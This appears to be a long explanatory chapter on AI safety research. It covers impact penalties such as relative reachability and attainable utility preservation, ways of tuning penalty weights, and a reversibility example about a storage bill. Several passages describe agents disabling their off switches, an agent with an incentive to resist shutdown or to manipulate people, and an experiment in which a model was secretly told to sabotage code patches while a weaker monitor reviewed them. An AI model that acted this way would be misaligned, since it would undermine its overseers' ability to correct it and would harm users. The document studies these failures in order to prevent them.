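One measure of an AI's impact is the largest difference that switching it on makes to the probability of any one description of the world. The AI estimates these probabilities in advance, so effects that nobody could have predicted don't count. If it makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a very close election, its impact is still low, because nobody could have predicted the result from the breakfast.

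Taking the largest difference makes *R* very small unless the AI controls nearly everything, so it barely changes when the AI ruins a single thing. Suppose there are 20 measurements, each equally likely to be high or low, so that each of about a million descriptions has a probability of one in a million. If the AI permanently fixes one measurement and leaves the others alone, half the descriptions become impossible and the rest become twice as likely, so *R* is only one in a million. It rises to about one in a thousand when the AI has fixed ten measurements and reaches one half only at 19. Adding up the differences and halving the total would give 0.5 after the first measurement. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their formula, and this calculation suggests that a designer would need one.

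They also consider measuring impact by how much the AI changes the expected value of many different utility functions. Later researchers used a similar approach.

A low-impact AI may be unable to do anything useful, since even a helpful answer changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the AI's output from the penalty, but then the penalty doesn't limit the output's effects. Another suggestion is to use two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each is designed to consider only worlds in which the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each answer counts as low impact, but together the two answers make the laser hit the asteroid. Many AIs that each have a low impact could also combine to have a large and dangerous one.

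### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Later measures ask what an action makes impossible. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max<sub>π</sub> E[γ<sub>*r*</sub><sup>*N*</sup>],

where *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y* under policy π, and γ<sub>*r*</sub> is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A state that takes longer to reach gets a lower value, and a state the agent can never reach gets zero. Without discounting (γ<sub>*r*</sub> = 1), reachability is just the highest probability of ever getting there.

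A plain reversibility penalty, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, is 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′). It reaches its maximum once the agent can't return to the baseline state, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. If the task itself requires an irreversible action, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid other damage.

Relative reachability looks at every state instead of one:

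*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*y*</sub> max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0).

This is the average loss of reachability over all |*S*| states, compared with the baseline. Gains don't count.

In a simple example, a vase is intact or broken and an agent is on the left or the right, which gives four states. The agent can change sides or break the vase in one step, and nobody can repair the vase. The agent starts on the left with the vase intact. It can still reach all four states if it does nothing, but only the two with a broken vase if it breaks the vase. Without discounting, the penalty for breaking it is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

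With a discount factor of 0.9, the reachability of each state is as follows.

| State | After doing nothing | After moving right | After breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, intact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Left, broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Right, broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Relative reachability penalty** | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.475 |
| **Plain reversibility penalty** | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

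Discounting slightly penalizes moving, since it takes a step to get back. Both penalties are ten times as large for breaking the vase as for moving, so with a single vase neither is much better than the other.

The two penalties differ when there is more than one vase to break. With two vases there are eight states. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, and breaking both makes three quarters unreachable. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty is therefore 0.5 for one vase and 0.75 for both, while the plain penalty is 1 in either case.

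The improvement is smaller than it looks, though. Breaking *n* vases gives a penalty of 1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so the penalty for breaking a hundred is only about twice the penalty for breaking one. Once an agent has broken ten, breaking any number of others adds at most 0.001. This happens because the formula counts complete descriptions of the room, and each broken vase halves the number that remain possible. A designer can avoid this by counting broader goals, such as "vase 7 is intact", whatever the condition of the others. Each of a hundred vases then accounts for a hundredth of the total.

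### Attainable utility

Attainable utility preservation, the method Turner and colleagues propose, uses goals of this broader kind. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R*<sub>*N*</sub> besides its main one. For each, the agent learns *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*), the total reward it could collect if it took action *a* now and then pursued only *R*<sub>*i*</sub>. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

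Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Penalty(*s*, *a*)/Scale(*s*).

The scale is usually the sum of the *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The auxiliary goals serve only to measure how much an action changes what the agent could do, and the agent never pursues them.

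Different goals often depend on the same things. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, it becomes harder to make any of the products that need the machine, including whichever one the designers really wanted. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random and found that five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They would have expected to need an enormous number if the goals had been unrelated, because they would have had to keep drawing until one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

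Unlike relative reachability, this penalty also counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. Although nobody minds if the agent gets better at what its designers want, penalizing gains helps discourage it from disabling its off switch. Suppose someone is about to switch the agent off. If the agent does nothing, it won't be able to pursue any of its auxiliary goals. Disabling the switch lets it still pursue all of them, which is a gain compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would therefore be zero, whereas a penalty on all changes would be large.

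This works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. In one example, it has two steps in which to disable the switch. Doing nothing in the first step hardly changes how long the agent could stay on, because it could still disable the switch in the second. Turner and colleagues calculate that the penalty for disabling it immediately is therefore only 1, instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor in their experiments. Simulating several further steps of inaction restores the larger penalty.

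Penalizing gains has a drawback too, because an impact penalty can discourage changes that people would want. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job.

### Sushi, vases and conveyor belts

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and measures in small grid worlds, each built to expose one kind of bad behaviour.

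- In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a goal square. It can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Taking the sushi is interference.
- In the vase world, a belt carries a vase towards its end, where it will fall and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. Putting it back on afterwards is offsetting.
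- In the box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one pushes it somewhere the agent can still move it from. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box.

| Baseline | Sushi: measures that led to interference | Vase: measures that led to offsetting | Box: measures that led to a cornered box |
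|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability, attainable utility | None | Unreachability |
| Inaction | None | All discounted measures, and all that count gains as well as losses | Unreachability |
| Stepwise inaction | None | None | Unreachability |

With one discounted version of attainable utility, which counted only losses, the agent sometimes avoided offsetting, probably because its training hadn't converged. The undiscounted measures that count only losses prevented offsetting for a better reason. They don't penalize taking a vase off a belt, because that is reversible, so there is nothing to offset.

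Unreachability passed the sushi test by accident. The agent can never return to the starting state in that world, so the penalty is always at its maximum and can't influence what the agent does. The same insensitivity made unreachability fail in the box world. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both passed all three tests. Undiscounted relative reachability also passed all three with the inaction baseline.

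The test conditions favoured the penalties. For each combination, the researchers chose the penalty size that gave the best true performance, which a designer usually can't measure. They also gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if the agents did nothing. An agent without a penalty did well in two of the three worlds, scoring 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so those two tests mainly detect harm that the penalty itself introduces.

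Turner and colleagues ran similar tests, changing one part of their own method at a time. The full version passed all five. When they measured change from the starting state, the agent stopped a pallet that was moving towards a person, another case of interference. With an inaction baseline, it rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt. When they penalized only losses, it disabled its off switch. The original form of relative reachability, with an inaction baseline, failed both the vase test and the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass every test with a stepwise baseline and a penalty for gains. If so, their method's success on these tests owes more to those two choices than to its auxiliary goals.

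The two groups got different results in one case. Agents that measured change from the starting state left the off switch alone in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments but disabled it in Turner and colleagues'.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Relative reachability seems reasonable, but its formula doesn't follow from any account of why side effects matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from such an account. A broken vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for leaving the world in a state where it could do well on an unknown next task:

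*r*<sub>aux</sub>(*s*) = β *D*(*s*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *F*(*i*) *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*).

Here *F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state *i*, and *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) is the expected discounted reward for reaching it from *s*, which is γ<sup>*n*</sup> if it takes *n* steps. The factor *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the formula reduces to a reversibility reward.

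In this form the reward leads to interference, because a person who eats the sushi makes all future sushi tasks impossible. To define interference, the paper considers an agent that has no task and receives only the extra reward. The agent has an incentive to interfere if it can earn more reward than it would by following the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

Even a world with two states can give an agent an incentive to interfere. By default, the world moves from the first state to the second and can't return, but the agent can hold it in the first. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* shows that the agent gains by holding it there whenever *F*(1st) > (1 − γ) *F*(2nd), where *F* is the probability that a state is the next goal and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the agent will interfere unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to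 be the next goal.

To prevent this, the researchers add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one gets its reward only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs *n* steps and the reference agent *n*′, the reward is the smaller of γ<sup>*n*</sup> and γ<sup>*n*′</sup>. The real agent no longer gains by saving the sushi, because the reference agent let the person eat it and can't complete any task that needs it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a world without chance events, this removes every incentive to interfere. The incentives are then the same as under the older relative reachability formula.

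In the sushi world, agents that computed this reward exactly interfered in every episode without the reference agent and never with it. Agents that estimated the reward with a neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it. In a harder puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. Agents with the estimated reward caused an average of 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for agents that had no penalty or a plain reversibility reward.

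### When undoing one's own work is right

The 2020 paper also reversed its lead author's earlier preference for the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, which will let in a wind that knocks over and breaks a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulated future includes the wind. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing more, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. An inaction baseline compares the world with one in which the agent stayed at home and the vase survived, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

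Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want the agent to do it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. In the belt example, the agent would earn a reward for every moment the vase is intact, so it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Similarly, the storage company could credit the agent for the lower bill each month instead of once, when it moves the files.

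Lindner and colleagues raise three difficulties. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore other side effects of the finished task. Many tasks have no clear finished state. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. The storage agent would likewise have a reason to stop a colleague from restoring the archived files. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem, which seems right because every known baseline either forbids some desirable offsetting or permits some that is harmful.

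### When chance decides what would have happened

The proof against interference also assumes that things could go only one way without the agent. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the example of a person who may walk into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the others.

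Comparing averages can miss an agent's effects. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of breaking a vase. An agent that always stops the person but then breaks the vase itself 10% of the time leaves the probability of a broken vase unchanged, so its measured impact is zero. The paper suggests comparing each outcome with what would have happened under the same chance events. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator.

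In a chaotic world, comparing individual outcomes creates the opposite problem. Almost anything the agent does will eventually change the weather, so every action seems to have an enormous effect. According to Lindner and colleagues, the agent will then either do nothing or, if the designer lowers the penalty, be largely unrestrained. They recommend returning to probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed. That would help with the weather but bring back the problem with the vase. A designer might use averages for things like the weather and individual outcomes for things like vases, but would have to decide in advance which things matter.

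### Whose options count

Impact penalties are appealing partly because they seem to avoid the hard problem of specifying what people value. Critics reply that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because the penalty would still depend on the weight of the waste rather than the harm it does.

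In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna largely accepts this objection. She thinks it is probably impossible to build a measure of impact that is both useful and independent of human values. She discusses an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the loss may matter if it is some special kind, and the agent can't tell whether it matters without knowing something about what people want.

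She replies that preferences can enter the measure in a limited way, through the description of the world or the weights on different options. She is less certain that this is easier than learning human values in general, but a separate term for low impact might make the agent's reward easier for people to interpret.

Choosing what the state description includes seems to work better than choosing weights for the states, at least for relative reachability. Suppose the room with the vase also contains a dead leaf, either whole or crushed. There are now eight states, and crushing the leaf makes half of them unreachable, so without discounting the penalty is 0.5, the same as for breaking the vase. If the designer gives 90% of the weight to states with an intact vase and is indifferent to the leaf, the penalty for breaking the vase rises to 0.9, but the penalty for crushing the leaf stays at 0.5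 because half the weight is on states in which the leaf is whole. To make that penalty small, the designer would have to put nearly all the weight on states in which the leaf is already crushed, so it is much simpler to leave the leaf out of the description.

The objection still applies to Turner and colleagues' random goals. Nobody put any values into the goals, but the researchers had already decided what the grid worlds contained, which was crates, vases and people, but no dust. Random goals defined over every detail of a real room would mostly concern things like the position of the dust, and would probably not protect the vase as well.

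*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) makes the choice explicit by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models that each judge one aspect of an action.

For the storage agent, the designer would have to list what should remain possible, such as restoring each customer's records after a failure. If the list includes that, deleting the backup volume (E) carries a heavy penalty. If it covers only the ability to create and resize volumes, deleting the backup may carry almost none. The list therefore reflects what the company values, but the designer can write it without knowing how likely a failure is or how much it would cost, which the hidden-cost column requires.

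## Setting the size of an impact penalty

After choosing what counts as impact, a designer has to decide how much proxy reward justifies one more unit of it. This amount is λ, the weight on the penalty, which some papers call β. If λ is too small, the reward outweighs the penalty and the agent behaves like a maximizer, while if λ is too large, the agent does nothing.

Suppose the storage company measures the impact of each action in its own units: 0 for doing nothing, 1 for compressing logs (A), 2 for archiving cold files (B), 4 for deleting duplicates after a snapshot (C), 20 for deleting old volumes without a snapshot (D), and 50 for deleting the backup volume (E). The agent maximizes the saving minus λ times the impact.

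| λ, in dollars per unit of impact | Chosen action | Saving | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 150 | None | $0 | $0 |
| 50 to 150 | B | $300 | $300 |
| 12.50 to 50 | C | $400 | $400 |
| 10 to 12.50 | D | $600 | $100 |
| Below 10 | E | $900 | −$9,100 |

The agent switches to a more drastic action when λ falls below the extra saving per extra unit of impact. D saves $200 more than C and has 16 more units of impact, so the agent prefers D to C once λ is below $12.50. The agent never chooses A, because B saves more per unit of impact.

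### What the number means

A value of λ can't be interpreted without its units. If the company counted savings in cents, every threshold in the table would be 100 times as high.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) tests attainable utility preservation in grid worlds where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The agent can then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty before scaling equals everything it could have achieved on those goals by doing nothing. The penalty is divided by that same quantity, which gives exactly 1. With a penalty weight of λ, the agent therefore nets 1 − λ for finishing, and never finishes if λ is above 1. The scaling doesn't adjust for the units of the main reward, so if the goal were worth 50, the threshold would be 50.

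Turner suggests reading λ, the weight on the penalty, loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the proxy might be. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner et al., 2022) gives the trade-off a firmer basis. It shows that if an agent will learn its true objective only later, its best policy trades the proxy reward against its ability to do well on a range of future tasks. The weight on that ability depends on when the agent learns the objective. If the agent discounts each step by a factor of 0.99 and learns the objective after 10 steps, its abilities at that moment count for 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 90%, of their full value. If it learns the objective after 200 steps, they count for 13%. A designer who expects to correct the agent soon should therefore make it more careful about preserving options.

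### Starting high and lowering the penalty

The usual advice is to start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does useful work. Suppose the storage company starts at $240 and halves λ each time. At $240 the agent does nothing, and at $120 it archives the cold files. The company could stop there. If it keeps halving λ, the agent still archives the files at $60, deletes duplicates at $30 and $15, and deletes the backup volume at $7.50.

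The company sees only the savings, which rise from $300 to $400 to $900, so the last step looks best. It therefore has to decide beforehand how large a saving is enough. It also needs to know that its steps are small enough not to jump from a useful action to a disastrous one.

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2020) works out when this holds. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and the best reasonable plan is worth 0.3 more than the worst one. A catastrophic plan can gain at most 1, so it can't beat doing nothing until λ falls below 1 divided by the plan's impact. By the time λ has fallen to 0.3 divided by the largest impact of a reasonable plan, the agent prefers some reasonable plan to everything worse. If every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, the second value of λ is at least 10 × 0.3 = 3 times the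 first, so a designer who halves λ each time can't skip the range between them.

The gap is relative, so the designer can't use it to decide where to start. TurnTrout recommends choosing a unit small enough to be safe, such as the impact of making one paperclip, and raising the allowed impact in steps of that size.

A commenter on the post objected that a plan with an enormous impact might have an even larger utility, and preferred a hard cap on impact to an exchange rate. TurnTrout replied that the post's argument assumes bounded utility. That answers the objection for a storage bill, since nobody can save more than the whole bill. If a proxy has no natural maximum, the designer would have to impose one for the reply to work.

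The assumption that catastrophes have a high measured impact is harder to guarantee. Suppose the company's measure covers only the ability to create and resize volumes, and gives E an impact of 4 instead of 50. E then saves $225 per unit of impact, more than any other action, so it is the first thing the agent does when λ falls below $225. Every value of λ low enough for the agent to act at all is now disastrous, so starting with a high λ and lowering it gives no warning.

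Lowering λ also requires watching the agent at each setting. An agent that plans with a model of the world can use the new value without retraining. An agent that learns by trial and error has to train again, and training tends to go in the opposite direction, starting with a small penalty and raising it. If the penalty is large from the start, the agent learns to do nothing before it has learned the task.

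### One auxiliary goal in a large grid

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Simple patterns can develop chaotically. SafeLife adds an agent that can move, create or destroy adjacent cells, or do nothing. No cell is born or dies right next to the agent, so the agent can disturb a pattern just by walking past.

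The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward, and damage to them is the side effect. The researchers measured this damage by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the side effect score.

The earlier grid worlds had dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions, so a random reward for every state would be impossible to learn. The researchers instead let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reduced each view of the grid to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Nobody labelled any side effects or chose what the number should represent. The agent spent the next million steps learning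 how much of this reward it could collect from each situation, and the last 3.9 million learning the real task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The main baseline was an agent trained with the same learning method, PPO, but without a penalty. Another agent received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state.

| Task | Side effects under attainable utility preservation (no penalty = 100%) | Its task reward compared with no penalty | Simple penalty on changed cells |
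|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, even less reward |
| Create cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells, easy | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |

On three of the four tasks, the agent therefore caused fewer side effects without giving up reward. This is surprising because a penalty can only lower the reward that a perfect optimizer earns. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped an imperfect learner find better strategies.

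The simple penalty did better than it would in most real settings. Three of the tasks are static, so the agent causes nearly every cell change, and counting changed cells comes close to counting side effects. In the task where yellow cells appear at random, the penalty also counted changes the agent hadn't caused, and the agent moved erratically.

The 28% figure is probably optimistic. In a separate comparison of settings on the same task, the default version caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalized agent and earned 98% as much reward. Results varied between randomly generated sets of levels, and the main experiments tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, side effects tended to increase, though each penalized version still caused fewer than the unpenalized agent.

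A final λ of 0.1 produced a useful agent, and 0.5 produced a more cautious one. The agent stopped moving at still larger values. These values aren't comparable with those from the earlier grid worlds, because the SafeLife version doesn't divide the penalty by a scale. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one made the results worse, although more goals had helped in the earlier tests. The researchers couldn't explain this, so a designer has little guidance when choosing the number of goals for a new environment.

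Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, from a company that makes software for tracking machine learning experiments, describes a similar search in SafeLife with a different penalty. On the task with random yellow cells, agents got either moderately high reward or low side effects, but never both. Each agent's overall score was

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects,

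and every agent scored below zero, which is what an agent that does nothing would get. But this score contains an exchange rate of its own. Under it, a side effect score of 0.5 cancels out a perfect reward earned instantly. An evaluator who weighted side effects at 50 instead of 200 might have ranked some of these agents above doing nothing.

### Charging only for the final state

The length of a job can also change the effect of a given λ. If the agent is penalized at every step for being far from the baseline, a job that takes ten times as long can incur ten times the penalty for the same result. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proposes distance-impact penalties, which use a measure of distance between states, and proves that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact.

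A simple penalty with this property charges the agent whenever its distance from the baseline grows and refunds it whenever the distance shrinks. If *d*<sub>*t*</sub> is the distance after step *t*, the charges add up to

(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>0</sub>) + (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) + … + (*d*<sub>*T*</sub> − *d*<sub>*T*−1</sub>) = *d*<sub>*T*</sub> − *d*<sub>0</sub>.

Penalties for intermediate changes cancel out, so λ becomes the penalty per unit of lasting change, however long the task takes. An agent can take a database offline for maintenance and bring it back with no net penalty.

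The same cancellation hides temporary harm. If the storage agent removes the backup volume for a week and then restores it, the penalty is zero, although a failure during that week would have destroyed the customers' records. Someone also has to decide when the job ends, because a loss that appears only afterwards adds nothing to the penalty.

Griffin and colleagues also study how sensitive an agent's behaviour is to errors in the penalty, and prove conditions under which a wrong penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. In the storage example, the agent chooses C for every λ between $12.50 and $50, so an error of a factor of two in either direction from $25 would not change its choice. Griffin and colleagues tested the penalties only in grid worlds, where the agents avoided side effects and still completed their tasks.

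### Adjusting the penalty while the agent works

Overman and Bayati, who use evaluators' scores in place of auxiliary goals, let λ change during deployment. Their agent also scores each possible action itself. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the evaluators' scores for it and their scores for a safe default, such as deferring to a person. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and sets

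λ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = λ<sub>*t*</sub> + η(ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> − α),

where α is the rate of violations the designer will accept and η controls the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one violation, which gives a rate of one in 20.

They prove that the average loss over the first *n* actions is at most

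α + ((λ̄ − λ<sub>0</sub>)/η + 1)/*n*,

where λ<sub>0</sub> is the starting value and λ̄ is a level at which the agent always chooses the default. The proof is short. Above λ̄ there are no losses, so λ can never rise more than one step past it. Since λ records the running total of losses minus the allowed rate, that total can't grow without limit either. If λ̄ = 3, λ<sub>0</sub> = 0 and η = 0.3, the excess over α is at most 11/*n*, which is 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.1 after 10,000.

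The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires a default that is always available and never harmful, finitely many states and actions, and evaluators whose scores distinguish every other action from the default. The system also has to observe each loss correctly. A delay of up to *D* steps adds *D*/*n* to the bound, and random errors that average to zero add a term that shrinks over time. A systematic error can permanently add its full size to the bound. For example, if a judge overlooks a tenth of all violations, more data won't correct the error.

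This guarantee holds even if the evaluators are poor. If they gave random scores, λ would still rise after each violation until the agent retreated to the default. Good evaluators make the agent more useful at the same rate of violations, and the experiments have to show by how much.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite, a coding benchmark. The patches differed in how much work the model could put into them. Half the time, the researchers secretly told the model to insert a security flaw into the most thorough patch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed each patch in ten calls, with only four random files for context. The least thorough patch, which was never sabotaged, served as the default.

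The last column of the table is a comparison that the paper doesn't make. It gives the expected result of choosing at random between the most and least thorough patches, with the odds set to produce the same share of sabotaged patches.

| Method | Sabotaged patches deployed | Issues solved | Issues solved by the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.01 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
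| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 0.15 | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method keeps sabotage close to the chosen rate, as the theory predicts. But it solves only one to four more of the 300 issues than the coin does, so the reviewers seem to have contributed little. This is probably because the agent's own scores rewarded the number of steps spent on a patch rather than whether the patch worked.

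Using the coin requires knowing in advance how often the thorough patch is sabotaged, and the method's advantage is clearer when that rate changes. In another test, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% for the middle hundred issues. With a target of 5%, the method deployed sabotaged patches in 6.1% of those issues, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

The second set of experiments used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, an agent without a penalty committed violations in 21.5% of steps and earned a reward of 54.0. Setting a target of 10% lowered violations to 10.9% of steps and the reward to 49.0, while an agent that always chose the least unethical action earned 35.0. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target lowered violations from 30% to 8.2% of steps and the reward from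 435 to 332. The default in these games was the action with the fewest violations according to a model's labels, so the system already had a good estimate of the harm before it acted, which the storage company lacks for its hidden costs.

Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable penalty with a fixed λ in a grid where an agent harmed animals by entering their cells. Animals were common in summer and rare in winter. The agent with the adjustable penalty earned a reward of 70 and the one with the fixed penalty earned 62, at nearly equal violation rates (22.9% and 22.5%). In winter, the agent with the fixed penalty once waited 33 steps in one place.

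Rare disasters need another safeguard, as the paper acknowledges. If the storage company set α to 5%, the guarantee would allow the agent to delete the backup volume in one job out of 20, at an expected cost of $500 per job, whereas the engineer deletes it in one job out of 100. The update also lowers λ after every harmless action, so the agent takes greater and greater risks until something goes wrong. In principle λ could become negative, which would reward the agent for alarming the evaluators, but the coding experiment stopped it at zero. Setting α = 0 prevents this drift and limits total violations to 11 in the example above, but if even one of those is irreversible, raising λ afterwards can't undo it.

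### Objections to penalizing impact

In a chaotic world, no state ever recurs exactly. For example, the air in a room never returns to the same arrangement. Every action, including inaction, is therefore irreversible, so if an impact measure compares exact states, no value of λ separates good actions from bad ones.

A measure based on abilities avoids much of this problem. However the air moves, breaking a vase takes away a person's ability to put flowers in it. SafeLife provides some evidence for this. In the task with random yellow cells, the penalty on changed cells left the agent with almost no reward, while attainable utility preservation reduced side effects and raised the reward. The measure still depends on auxiliary goals that concern things like vases rather than air molecules.

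An impact measure may also miss effects that an agent causes through a person or another system. If the storage agent recommends a deletion and a colleague carries it out, a measure that treats the colleague's decision as part of the background assigns the agent no impact. Changing λ doesn't help, since any multiple of zero is zero. A comment on the forum post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* points out that an agent has an incentive to manipulate people if it isn't penalized for their reactions, but may try to control what they do if it is. A partial answer is to count the predictable results of the agent's own requests and leave out decisions that people would have made anyway. This requires a good model of how people and other systems respond, and it still leaves cases where nobody can say whose decision it was.

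Another objection is that a penalty forbids large good effects, such as curing cancer. Krakovna and colleagues reply that, as with the omelette, a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty. That works if the side effects bring little extra reward. If a cure is worth 100,000 points and needs 1,000 units of impact, λ has to be below 100. With λ that low, the agent will also take any shortcut that gains more than 100 points per unit of impact, including some that people would hate.

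The designer could instead exempt the intended effect from the penalty by measuring distance from a world without cancer and without terrible side effects. The forum post *Low Impact Versus Low Side Effects* points out that the agent may be unable to reach such a world, and will then trade off different ways of falling short of it. Taking control of everyone's brain might bring the agent closer to that world on most measurements. For a very large goal, the penalty therefore needs to reflect much more of what people value than it does for a storage bill.

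Attainable utility preservation also measures what the agent can do, but people care about what they can do themselves. Suppose the storage agent moves customers' files to an account that only it can open. The agent can still do everything it could before, so the penalty is small, but the customers have lost access to their files. Turner argues for measuring the agent's abilities because designers will correct its objective later, and the agent must then still be able to achieve the corrected one. If the company notices the mistake, it can tell the agent to move the files back, but only while the agent works and follows instructions. If the company has already replaced the agent, the files may be gone. The company could reduce this risk by calculating some of the auxiliary values with a customer's permissions instead of the agent's.

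## Judging whether an action can be undone

An impact penalty such as relative reachability lowers an agent's reward when it closes off options. A gate only has to determine, before an action runs, whether someone could undo its effects.

"Undoing" an action can mean exact restoration or compensation. Exact restoration brings back the earlier state, as when an engineer decompresses a log file and gets the original, byte for byte. Compensation makes up for part of an effect without restoring the earlier state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. An action is irreversible if neither is possible, as when someone deletes the only copy of a photograph.

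These labels are too vague to use until someone specifies who can restore what, at what cost and until when. With more invented details, the answers for the storage bill might look like this.

| Action | What can come back | Who can do it | Cost | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Compress logs | The original logs | The agent | A few minutes of computing | No deadline |
| B. Archive cold files | All the files | The agent | A retrieval fee and a wait | While the archive exists |
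| C. Delete duplicates after a snapshot | The files as they were at the snapshot | An engineer | An hour's work | 30 days, when the snapshot expires |
| D. Delete old volumes without a snapshot | Nothing | Nobody | – | – |
| E. Delete the backup volume | Nothing | Nobody | – | – |

The rows aren't independent. If the snapshot that protects C is on the backup volume, deleting that volume (E) makes C irreversible too.

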